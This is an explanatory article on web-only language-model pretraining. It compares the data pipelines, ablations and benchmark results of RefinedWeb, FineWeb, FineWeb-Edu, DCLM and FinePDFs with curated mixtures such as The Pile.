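# Training language models on Common Crawl alone: RefinedWeb, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC

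## What does web-only pretraining mean, and how did RefinedWeb test it?

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens. Much pretraining text comes from the web, usually from Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that publishes periodic snapshots of web pages. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month.

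Web-only pretraining means training a language model on text from a general web crawl such as Common Crawl, without separately collected books, research papers, code or encyclopedias. Before 2023, most builders of large models expected this to produce a worse model. Then the team behind the Falcon models, at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, built a web-only dataset called RefinedWeb and reported that models trained on it matched or beat models trained on curated mixtures. The result covers only some benchmarks, so curated text could still help elsewhere, and some kinds of filtering could still do harm. Three later datasets, FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, also draw on Common Crawl.

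Anyone using Common Crawl must first choose between WARC and WET files. WARC files hold each web server's raw response, including the page's full HTML. WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has already extracted from the HTML. Using WET files saves a lot of work, but their text tends to include menus, advertisements and other clutter, so several teams have extracted the text from the WARC files themselves.

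### The case for curated text before 2023

GPT-3 set the pattern of combining filtered web text with curated sources. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that unfiltered or lightly filtered Common Crawl tended to be of lower quality than more curated datasets. They therefore filtered the crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes and added sources they trusted. The final training mixture was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% a collection named WebText2, 16% two sets of books and 3% Wikipedia (the shares are rounded). They also repeated the trusted sources, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl.

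According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), OpenAI selected web pages with a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, trained on curated text from WebText, Wikipedia and books. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) puts the share that OpenAI discarded at about 98.7%. WebText could count as either web or curated text, since it consists of ordinary web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points of karma. Counting it as web text brings GPT-3's web share to 82%.

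Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) went much further towards curation with *The Pile*, 825 gibibytes of English text that they assembled from 22 sources for EleutherAI, an open research group. Common Crawl pages made up 18% of it, and a successor to WebText another 10%. The rest included biomedical papers (14%), books from a pirate library (12%), arXiv papers (9%), code from GitHub (8%) and US court opinions (6%). They argued for diverse sources because their topic analysis found programming, logic, physics and law largely missing from the Common Crawl portion, and they expected a model to pick up a new domain from a fairly small amount of text.

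The Pile paper tested this with three 1.3-billion-parameter models of the same design, each trained on a 40-gigabyte sample: one from The Pile, one from raw Common Crawl and one from CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts unseen text (lower is better). On arXiv papers, the Pile model scored 0.79 bits per byte, the raw-crawl model 1.26 and the CC-100 model 1.82. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the Pile and CC-100 models scored about the same, at 50.1% and 49.7%. The large gains were on the kinds of text that The Pile contains and a web crawl mostly lacks. They are useful for a model that has to handle papers and code, but they are weak evidence about general ability.

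In the same experiment, raw Common Crawl surprisingly beat the filtered CC-100 on The Pile's held-out text, although it lost badly on LAMBADA. Gao and colleagues suspected that CC-100's filter was the cause, since it drops pages that look either too similar to Wikipedia or too different from it. They warned later dataset builders not to let filtering destroy a crawl's diversity.

The other piece of evidence came from BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 112 billion tokens each and averaged their scores over 27 tasks. They concluded that mixing web crawls with curated sources improves results over Common Crawl alone, but their scores barely support this. The Pile scored 42.79%, and C4, a filtered Common Crawl dataset from 2019, scored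 42.77%. Only OSCAR, a more lightly processed crawl dataset, was clearly behind, at 41.72%. These results could fairly be read as showing that a well-filtered crawl had already caught up with the Pile. Two members of the team, Daniel Hesslow and Julien Launay, later worked on RefinedWeb.

The belief that unfiltered Common Crawl is worse than curated data spread partly by citation. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) cites earlier work for it, and eleven of that model's training sets come from The Pile. Unfiltered crawl text probably is worse, but it was still unclear whether better processing could fix it.

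### How the RefinedWeb pipeline works

The Falcon team tried web-only pretraining because it needed more text than curated sources could easily supply. Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling rules, a model of GPT-3's size would need at least 3.5 trillion tokens, about ten times what The Pile holds. Each curated source needs its own processing, yields limited text and may need a licence. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) therefore aimed for three to six trillion English tokens from Common Crawl alone, with no manual curation. The table lists the steps of their pipeline and how much of the original crawl was left after each.

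| Step | What it removes | Left after the step |
|---|---|---|
| URL blocking | Adult, gambling and fraudulent sites; common curated sources | 97.8% |
| Text extraction | Pages that yield no usable text | 96.3% |
| Language identification | Pages not in English, or without natural text | 47.5% |
| Repetition removal | Documents with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 36.0% |
| Document rules | Spam, keyword lists, strings of symbols | 30.2% |
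| Line rules | Leftover buttons, counters and similar lines | 23.3% |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Near copies of whole documents | 14.5% |
| Exact deduplication | Long passages that recur word for word | 11.7% |

Penedo and colleagues count documents up to language identification and tokens after it, so the last figure is not strictly a share of pages.

URL blocking comes first because it needs only the address and so takes little compute. The team combined a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a score based on suspicious words in the URL, weighted by severity. They found that off-the-shelf blocklists mistakenly included popular blogging platforms, and that crude word rules like C4's could easily remove medical and legal pages.

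The team extracted text from the WARC files with trafilatura, an open-source library designed to keep a page's main content and leave out headers, footers, menus and advertisements. A small classifier then scored each document by language, and the team dropped any whose top score was below 0.65, which mostly removed pages with no natural text. Keeping only English halved the collection. The team called the remaining documents, about 48% of the original number, RW-Raw.

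The team then applied heuristic filters, fixed rules taken largely from DeepMind's work on its Gopher model. These rules drop documents that repeat themselves too much, are unusually long or short, or contain too many symbols for their number of words. The team also added its own rules to remove unwanted lines that survived extraction, such as a "3 comments" counter or a "Home" button. If these rules would remove more than 5% of a document, the whole document is dropped. The resulting dataset, RW-Filtered, keeps about 23% of the crawl.

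Deduplication cut that in half again. The fuzzy stage uses MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them in full. It works well on templated pages, such as licences in which only the names differ. The exact stage removes any run of more than 50 tokens that appears elsewhere word for word. The team chose strict settings because looser ones, like those of The Pile, removed fewer duplicates and gave worse models. The collection was too large to compare at once, so they split it into 100 parts, deduplicated each separately, and kept a list of URLs so that a page the crawler had revisited would not reappear in a later part.

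RefinedWeb's pipeline contains no quality classifier. Apart from language identification, Penedo and colleagues avoided machine-learned filters because they did not want to add undesirable biases, and they cite work showing that heavy filtering can disproportionately remove text by and about minorities. A classifier like GPT-3's, which used Wikipedia and books as examples of good text, would also have let curated sources influence which web pages were kept. Leaving it out makes RefinedWeb a cleaner test of web-only pretraining than a classifier-filtered crawl would have been.

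RefinedWeb also blocked Wikipedia, arXiv and similar sites at the URL stage, even though all of them are on the web. The authors expected people to combine the dataset with curated corpora, as the Falcon team did for its own large models, and wanted to avoid including those sources twice. This put the RefinedWeb models at a disadvantage in the experiment, because a web-only model could normally get a good deal of encyclopedic and scientific text from the crawl, and these models had to do without pages from those sites.

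The full dataset contained about five trillion tokens. The team released 600 billion of them, along with two of its models. The published conference abstract by Penedo and colleagues gives 500 billion for the same release. The difference probably comes from how the text is split into tokens, since the Technology Innovation Institute's dataset card for *falcon-refinedweb* gives 500 to 650 billion depending on the method used.

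### The controlled test

To compare datasets, the team trained models that were identical except for their training text. They did this at two sizes, with one-billion-parameter models trained on 27 billion tokens and three-billion-parameter models trained on 60 billion. They scored each model by its average zero-shot accuracy (accuracy without any worked examples) on six tasks. These include HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to a short description), PIQA (everyday physical common sense) and ARC (school science questions). The team picked these tasks because small models give consistent results on them.

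| Training text | 1B parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR-22.01 | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| RW-Raw | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| RW-Filtered | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| OSCAR-21.09 | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), a later paper by the same team, reprints the test with an estimated standard deviation of 0.69 points. It treats a gap of that size as likely to be real and a gap of twice that size, 1.38 points, as very likely to be real. RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile exceeds 1.38 points for both the smaller model (2.8 points) and the larger one (1.9 points). Its lead over C4 is 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger, which the team calls inconclusive. RefinedWeb's clear advantage over C4 is size, since C4 holds only about 360 billion tokens, too few for the models the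 team wanted to train.

C4, a web-only dataset from 2019, also beat The Pile, by 2.3 points at the smaller size. A year earlier, Le Scao and colleagues had found the two datasets practically tied. Their BigScience models were slightly larger and trained on about four times as many tokens, but the most obvious explanation for the different results is that they tested on 27 tasks and RefinedWeb on six. If so, the size of The Pile's deficit depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. Common-sense questions in everyday English are closer to typical web text than to the court opinions and biomedical abstracts in The Pile. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* acknowledges that web-only models would probably compare poorly with Pile-trained ones on code.

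The team then trained two models for longer, with 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters, on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb each. Penedo and colleagues report that, on a broader set of tasks taken from the GPT-3 and PaLM papers, these models clearly outperformed public models trained on The Pile and matched GPT-3 models at similar compute. The RefinedWeb models did use somewhat more compute, though. According to the appendix to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, the smaller model used 32 petaflop/s-days against 27 for its GPT-3 counterpart, and the larger one used 182 against 140, which is 30% more. The team also trained each model only once, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary from run to run.

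The GPT-3 comparison is less controlled than the small-scale test. OpenAI used different code and, in its paper, a different evaluation setup. RefinedWeb also plots scores obtained by querying OpenAI's models directly, but OpenAI kept details of those models secret, and Le Scao and colleagues had to infer their sizes from their performance. The match with GPT-3 is good evidence that web-only training still works over a longer run, but it can't isolate the effect of the data.

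The comparison leaves out LLaMA, a family of models Meta had released a few months earlier, with 82% of its training text from web crawls and the rest from sources such as books, papers and code. LLaMA would have been a more current baseline than GPT-3, which was three years old by then. However, Meta trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, four times as many as the RefinedWeb models got, so a LLaMA win could have come from the extra training. Without LLaMA, the paper shows that web-only models keep up with the mixtures of 2020 and 2021, but not whether they keep up with the best mixture available in 2023.

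### Source or processing?

The controlled test compares a carefully cleaned crawl with The Pile as released, so the datasets differ in both where their text came from and how thoroughly it was cleaned. Penedo and colleagues helped separate these effects by applying their own filtering and deduplication to The Pile and training the one-billion-parameter model again. Its score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%.

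That closes 1.8 of the 2.8 points between The Pile and RefinedWeb. The remaining point falls between the two noise thresholds, so it may be real, but it is weak evidence of a difference. Before the heuristic filters and deduplication, web text scored 52.7%, slightly below the untreated Pile, and the two stages together added 3.5 points. On these tasks, cleaning made more difference than the choice of source, so a good part of the gain that the paper's subtitle, "Outperforming Curated Corpora with Web Data", attributes to web data came from the pipeline.

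Even this split is imperfect. The filters were designed for web prose, and their rules against symbols and odd formatting may remove source code and mathematical papers, which The Pile contains in quantity. When the Falcon team later prepared code for its large models, it had to adjust the heuristics to avoid losing too much of it, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*. So reprocessing probably increased The Pile's share of ordinary prose as well as cleaning it. Some of the 1.8 points could come from that increase, and the evaluation tasks include no code, so they would not reveal the loss.

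## Which filtering steps made FineWeb and DCLM better?

The RefinedWeb experiments compared whole stages of cleaning, so they could not show which rules within each stage helped. Two projects studied this in 2024 using ablations, experiments that change one step of a pipeline and hold the rest fixed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset whose lead author, Guilherme Penedo, had also led the RefinedWeb paper. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) presented DCLM, a benchmark for comparing ways of filtering the same crawl, and a dataset called DCLM-Baseline.

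### How the FineWeb team tested each step

The FineWeb team tested each processing choice by training models of 1.71 billion parameters with the same setup on different versions of the data. They trained two models per version, each with a different random sample of the text and different random starting weights, and compared the average results. Tests of filters used 28 billion tokens per model. The main deduplication tests used 350 billion, because a small sample contains few duplicates. The team trained over 70 models, which took about 80,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

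It scored them on eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The team picked benchmarks on which small models beat guessing, improve steadily during training and get similar scores from run to run. That is sensible, but it means FineWeb kept the steps that help on these eight tests.

FineWeb's first results agreed with RefinedWeb's. Text that trafilatura extracted from the WARC files produced better models than the WET text, and a set of basic filters, partly borrowed from RefinedWeb, improved the models further. After this filtering, about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots remained.

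### How MinHash finds near copies

The next step was deduplication with MinHash, which lists every run of five consecutive words in each document. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs that occur in either.

Computing *s* for every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so MinHash gives each document a short signature. A hash function turns every five-word run into a random-looking number, and the signature keeps only the smallest. If we pool the runs of two documents, each run is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two signatures match exactly when the run with the smallest number occurs in both documents, which happens with probability *s*.

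FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 buckets of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight minimums agree in at least one bucket. One bucket agrees with probability *s*^8, and all 14 fail to agree with probability (1 − *s*^8)^14. The chance of catching a pair is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*^8)^14.

RefinedWeb used the same method with 9,000 hash functions, about 80 times as many. The same formula, with the numbers changed, gives its chances.

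| Similarity *s* | FineWeb: 14 buckets of 8 | RefinedWeb: 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* gives the setting as 20 buckets of 450 hashes in its main text but 450 buckets of 20 in its appendix. The appendix must be right, since 20 buckets of 450 would catch only about a fifth of pairs that are 99% similar. RefinedWeb's cut-off is sharper than FineWeb's, but the FineWeb team accepted some extra errors near the cut-off to save compute and storage.

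If documents A and B each match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. The pipeline keeps one document from each cluster at random.

### Removing more copies barely helped

The FineWeb team first deduplicated all 96 snapshots against each other, working backwards from the newest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, models trained on this data were hardly better than models trained on data that had not been deduplicated, and much worse than models trained on RefinedWeb.

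To find out why, the team looked at one old snapshot, 2013-48. Global deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the removed text separately, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The team also read samples and found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages in the kept text, which supported the result.

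A plausible explanation is that good pages tend to stay online, so the crawler finds them again in later years, and deduplication keeps a newer copy and deletes the one from 2013. Junk that appeared only once has no later copy, so it stays in the 2013 data. Deduplication also leaves only one copy of each page across the whole dataset, so a page that stayed online for ten years counts no more than a spam page that lasted a week.

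The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on this data matched RefinedWeb's scores. The team hypothesizes that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can hurt performance. The largest clusters in RefinedWeb included worthless text such as cookie notices, domain-for-sale pages and a standard message from a WordPress plugin. The team also tried four lighter kinds of global deduplication on the separately deduplicated snapshots, such as keeping one document per URL or one copy of each line. These removed 71% to 85% of the remaining tokens, and all made the models worse.

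These tests are limited because each model was trained on 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, under 2%, so its training data included few of the remaining duplicates. A much larger sample of FineWeb would include many more.

Later work suggests that the problem with global deduplication was mainly that it reduced the weight of good pages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the pipeline to other languages, deduplicates globally within each language but records how many copies each document had. It then uses those counts to repeat some documents, a step called rehydration, which helped even in languages where deduplication alone did little. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines the two approaches. It removes exact copies globally, applies MinHash within 32 separate parts, and then removes repeated boilerplate passages.

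### FineWeb's filtering rules

FineWeb now matched RefinedWeb, but C4, the 2019 dataset, was still ahead on some benchmarks, especially HellaSwag. The team therefore tried C4's rules one at a time on the snapshot that C4 came from. The most effective single rule deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The other C4 rules together removed only about 7% and did better than the punctuation rule alone, so the team adopted them instead. One of them drops any page with a curly bracket, which is an easy way to remove stray code. It also removes pages about programming, and the team warns users that FineWeb probably contains little code.

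For its own rules the team made good use of the failed deduplication. It now had two versions of snapshot 2013-48, one known to be better than the other. It computed over 50 statistics on both, such as average line length, and looked for ranges of values that were more common in the worse version. This produced 16 candidate rules. The team tested each with 28-billion-token runs and chose three, which drop a document if:

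- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (10.1% of tokens removed);
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines (12.5% removed);
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7% removed).

The appendix gives the second threshold as 1%, so the released code is worth checking before reproducing the rule. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about one percentage point, which put it above C4's.

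The evidence for choosing these three rules over the other candidates is weak. All 16 candidates scored between 42.0% and 42.9%, and the team did not adopt the highest-scoring one, a rule about line length. With two models per candidate, differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. The evidence for the three rules combined is stronger, because the team confirmed the gain from each stage of the pipeline in longer runs.

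### FineWeb-Edu

The much larger gain came from a quality classifier, the kind of filter that the RefinedWeb team had deliberately avoided. The FineWeb team had Meta's open model Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They prompted it to add points cumulatively, with the first for some basic information on an educational topic and the third if the page is fit for teaching and introduces key ideas from the school curriculum. The team focused the prompt on primary and grade school because they didn't want high scores to go mainly to technical pages such as arXiv abstracts.

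Because running a 70-billion-parameter model over all of FineWeb would have taken a great deal of compute, the team used 410,000 of the scores to train a small regression model and kept the other 50,000 for validation. The small model predicts a page's score from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens this way still took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. The team kept pages with a rounded score of 3 or more, because stricter or looser cut-offs gave a worse balance between results on knowledge tests and on tests like HellaSwag. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

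After 350 billion tokens of training, scores rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. These are big gains for a change of data alone, but tests such as ARC, which asks science questions, resemble the text the classifier selects.

FineWeb-Edu's filter changed the mix of topics in the dataset. Education and teaching gained most, along with history, culture and politics, while business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and real estate shrank. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb also made the model better at predicting academic and reference text and worse at predicting social media posts. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, fell from 32.3 to 23.4 on arXiv papers and from 12.7 to 9.9 on Wikipedia's mathematics pages, but rose from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit posts. The worst result was on tweets in African American English, where perplexity rose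 from 247 to 575, although it also roughly doubled on the comparison set of tweets by white users.

### DCLM's fixed recipe

DCLM lets anyone compare filtering steps. Li and colleagues extracted 240 trillion tokens from all Common Crawl data between 2013 and 2022, leaving out later years partly to avoid text written by language models. Participants filter a random part of this pool, train a model with fixed code and settings, and test it on 53 tasks. The main measure is the CORE score, an average over 22 of these tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

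DCLM has five scales, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion training tokens to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. At each scale the starting pool is about 57 times as large as the training set. This ratio stops anyone from winning with a filter too strict to fill a large dataset.

To check whether small-scale results carry over to larger models, Li and colleagues compared the scores of ten filtering methods at smaller scales with their scores for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. The correlation was 0.84 for the smallest models, 0.96 for 1.4 billion parameters and 0.98 for 2.8 billion. This also gives some support to FineWeb's tests, which used models of similar size. But a high correlation over ten methods mostly shows that small-scale tests can separate good datasets from bad ones. They may still rank two good datasets wrongly.

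DCLM started with RefinedWeb's heuristic rules because RefinedWeb had beaten C4, RedPajama and Dolma in the first round of tests, even though RedPajama and Dolma include curated sources. It then compared text extraction methods using 1.4-billion-parameter models. Models trained on Common Crawl's WET files had a CORE score of 20.7, compared with 24.5 for text extracted with the trafilatura library and 24.1 with resiliparse. WET documents were about twice as long on average, mostly because of clutter. DCLM chose resiliparse, which runs eight times as fast as trafilatura.

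Deduplication raised CORE from 24.7 to 26.8 at the same scale. In the same experiment, removing exact copies gave 26.0 and MinHash gave 25.6, but doing both gave 25.0, which is hard to explain unless scores vary by about a point from run to run. With that much variation, the gap between trafilatura and resiliparse is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between either of them and WET is almost certainly real.

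Li and colleagues replaced MinHash with a Bloom filter for their final dataset because it is easier to run on very large collections. A Bloom filter is a compact record of which word sequences have already appeared. When the filter also removed repeated short paragraphs, of 5 to 12 tokens, a 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 32.5% on MMLU instead of 44.3%, while CORE hardly changed. The two runs also split the data differently, but the team had seen the same pattern in smaller runs. They point out that lists contain many short repeated lines, such as the ingredients of a recipe or the options of a multiple-choice question.

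### Which classifier, and trained on what?

Li and colleagues compared seven ways to select good documents, again with 1.4-billion-parameter models.

| Filter | What it selects | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Pages from the most linked-to sites | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | Documents that differ in meaning from the rest | 27.1 |
| Embedding classifier | Pages whose embeddings resemble good examples | 27.2 |
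| None | RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model rates as useful for training | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Text that a model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers predicts well | 29.0 |
| Top-k logits | Text whose words that same model finds likely | 29.2 |
| fastText | Pages whose words resemble good examples | 30.2 |

The simplest classifier, fastText, performed best. It scores a document only by which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur in it. DCLM trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web documents, then kept the highest-scoring 10% of the pool.

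The choice of good text made a surprisingly large difference. The team's best choice combined OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots, with questions and their top-rated answers from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens selected with this classifier, had a CORE score of 41.0. The score was 35.7 with Wikipedia as the good text and 37.5 with a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3. Looser cut-offs also lowered the score, to 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%.

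In a separate test in the same paper, the same training settings with no classifier gave a score of 38.3. A classifier that looks for pages like Wikipedia therefore seems to have made the dataset worse, and the GPT-3 mixture didn't help either. Model-based filtering was DCLM's most important step, but it only helped when the classifier was trained on the right examples. Nobody has a full explanation of why instructions and Reddit answers work so well. Most of the benchmarks consist of questions, so explanations and answers may resemble the test material more closely.

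People are not obviously better than filters at choosing training documents. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge whether 499 random documents would be useful for training, with three judgments per document. They then measured how well each filter separated the documents people liked from the rest, on a scale where 50% is chance. AskLLM scored highest, at about 82%, yet the model trained on its selections had a CORE score of only about 28.5. The best and worst fastText filters both scored about 73%, so matching human judgment did not show which filter would produce the better model. Li and colleagues suspect that people would choose too narrow a range of text. The labels were also noisy, with two annotators agreeing 71% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The results are decent evidence against using quick human ratings to choose a filter, and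 weaker evidence about what careful editors could do.

### DCLM-Baseline against FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline both keep roughly the top tenth of an already cleaned crawl, so they make a natural comparison. Li and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 0.28 trillion tokens from each dataset. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored higher on both CORE (48.9 against 41.9) and MMLU (50.8% against 37.3%).

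The MMLU gap depends heavily on how the test is run. The DCLM team's software checks which letter, A to D, the model gives the highest probability. LightEval, the software used for FineWeb's results, compares the probabilities of the full answers. When Li and colleagues ran MMLU through LightEval, without worked examples, the two models scored about the same, whereas their own software put DCLM-Baseline almost 10 points ahead. One possible reason is that training on DCLM-Baseline helps a model handle lettered options earlier, without teaching it many more facts. But LightEval may also miss real differences, since it gives Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B nearly identical scores, between 43% and 44%, while the other method spreads them from 56% to 62%. DCLM-Baseline's seven-point lead on CORE, which doesn't include MMLU, is better evidence that it is the stronger dataset.

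## Do curated sources still help, and what do the benchmarks miss?

RefinedWeb beat the Pile, which was then over two years old, and it also beat newer mixtures in DCLM's first round of tests. Li and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from each dataset. RefinedWeb scored 36.9 on CORE, compared with 35.3 for RedPajama and 35.0 for Dolma, which both include curated sources, and 34.2 for C4.

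This is weaker evidence for web-only training than it looks, because RedPajama and Dolma took their crawl text from WET files. In DCLM's extraction test, using WET text lowered the CORE score by more than three points, about twice RefinedWeb's lead here, so poor extraction could explain the whole gap. The result also depends on model size. RefinedWeb led RedPajama at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but RedPajama was slightly ahead at 412 million and 1.4 billion.

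### Mixing curated text into the crawl

A fairer test is to train on the same crawl text with and without curated sources. Li and colleagues did this with 1.4-billion-parameter models and 28.8 billion training tokens. In the mixed versions, 33% of the tokens came from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub, matching the proportions Meta used for its first LLaMA models.

| Crawl text | CORE, crawl only | CORE, one-third curated | Change |
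|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's crawl portion | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

Curated sources helped less when the crawl text was better. This makes sense because each curated token replaces a crawl token, and a DCLM-Baseline token is more useful for training than a C4 token. C4 gained more from the curated sources than RefinedWeb did, even though RefinedWeb excludes Wikipedia and arXiv, so one might expect it to gain the most.

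The drop in DCLM-Baseline's score with curated text is less certain than the table suggests. The same paper reports three different CORE scores for DCLM-Baseline at this scale, 30.2, 31.1 and 31.7, so scores seem to vary by more than a point between experiments. It is safer to conclude that curated text did not clearly help DCLM-Baseline than that it harmed it.

Another objection to the test is that it mixed heavily filtered web pages with curated text that had not gone through the same filter. Li and colleagues therefore ran their classifier over the curated sources too and added the best documents from one source at a time. The CORE score was 31.7 with no addition, 31.5 with arXiv, 31.0 with Wikipedia, 30.6 with books and 30.0 with GitHub. All four additions lowered the score, but they were compared with the same baseline, so a baseline run that scored high by chance would make every source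 look bad. The classifier was also trained on chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations, so it may choose code and research papers poorly.

The Falcon team had run a similar experiment on RefinedWeb, replacing between 1% and 100% of the web text with books, conversations or technical documents processed through a similar pipeline. No category clearly improved the average score at any proportion, and books and technical text lowered it when they made up more than half of the mixture. This result differs from the 1.4-point gain that Li and colleagues found for RefinedWeb, perhaps because the Falcon team added one category at a time and evaluated on different tasks.

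All of these tests used models of 1 to 1.4 billion parameters and at most 30 billion tokens, which limits what they could detect. In the source-by-source test, every MMLU score was between 24% and 27%, about what guessing gives, so MMLU would not have shown whether Wikipedia or books taught the models more facts. CORE consists mostly of language and common-sense tasks and doesn't test whether a model can write a working program, so it was unlikely to show a benefit from GitHub code. DCLM-Baseline holds 3.8 trillion tokens, so these models never came close to running out of good web text, and the results may not apply to a builder who needs more text than the filtered crawl can supply.

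### What larger models were trained on

Builders of larger models have mostly kept adding other sources, including the teams whose own tests found little benefit. A recent, unusually well-documented example is Gaperon, a family of French and English models from the French research institute Inria. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released its training data, code and hundreds of intermediate versions with their paper, *GAPERON*. The table compares it with the Falcon-RW models, which the Falcon team trained on RefinedWeb alone, and with three other cases.

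| Model | Training tokens | Text from a general crawl | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW (2023) | 350 billion | 100% | None |
| Falcon series (2023) | Up to 3.5 trillion | 84% | Books 6%, conversations 5%, code 3%, technical text 2% |
| Nemotron-CC test models (2024) | 1 trillion | 73% | 27% from other sources |
| DCLM's 7B model (2024) | 2.6 trillion | About 93%, then 70% in the final phase | Code and mathematics, then mathematics |
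| Gaperon (2025) | 2 to 4 trillion | Most of it | Papers, translations and code, with up to 25% instructions and mathematics late in training |

Li and colleagues added code and mathematics to the training data so their 7B model would be useful for those tasks. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, close to Llama 3 8B's 66.2%, with less than a sixth of the training compute. The score is therefore not a web-only result, though people often cite it as DCLM-Baseline's.

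It is also unclear how much the mathematics contributed. After two trillion tokens the model scored about 52% on MMLU, and almost all of the later gain came in the final phase. In that phase the team added 30% mathematics, kept only the top 7% of web documents instead of the top 10%, and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The lower learning rate probably explains a good part of the gain. A much shorter run, on 276 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline alone, reached about 51%, so the high learning rate was probably keeping the longer run's score down.

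Results from the same model show that CORE and MMLU are poor measures of some abilities. Before its context was extended, the model solved only about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Li and colleagues then trained it further on example instructions and answers, which raised its GSM8K score to 52.5% but lowered CORE and MMLU by one point each. Instruction data differs from a curated pretraining source, but the result shows that a dataset can greatly improve mathematics while slightly lowering CORE, so a small drop in CORE is not a good reason to reject code or papers.

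### Can the crawl supply specialised text itself?

Much of the text in curated sources, such as research papers and court opinions, is also on the open web, often as PDFs. RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline use only HTML pages. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a dataset of over three trillion tokens, in more than 1,000 languages, built from PDFs that Common Crawl found. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of the files in the crawl, but they tend to be long.

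Common Crawl cut off any file larger than one megabyte until April 2025, when it raised the limit to five megabytes. In one 2023 snapshot, this left 25.6% of PDFs incomplete, against about 2% of HTML files. The FinePDFs team tried to download about 300 million incomplete PDFs again from their original addresses and got 137 million usable files, roughly a tenth of the collection. So part of FinePDFs, including many of the largest files, comes from the live web rather than Common Crawl's archive.

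Text is also harder to extract from PDFs than from HTML. A PDF stores instructions for drawing characters at positions on a page, and often nothing about which characters form a paragraph or a column. Scanned documents may contain no text at all. The team trained a small classifier to identify scans, which it sent to a vision-language model that extracts text from an image of the page. It processed the other PDFs with software that is cheaper to run. On about 0.1% of pages, mostly blank or purely graphical ones, the vision model generated fluent paragraphs that weren't on the page, which the team then found and deleted.

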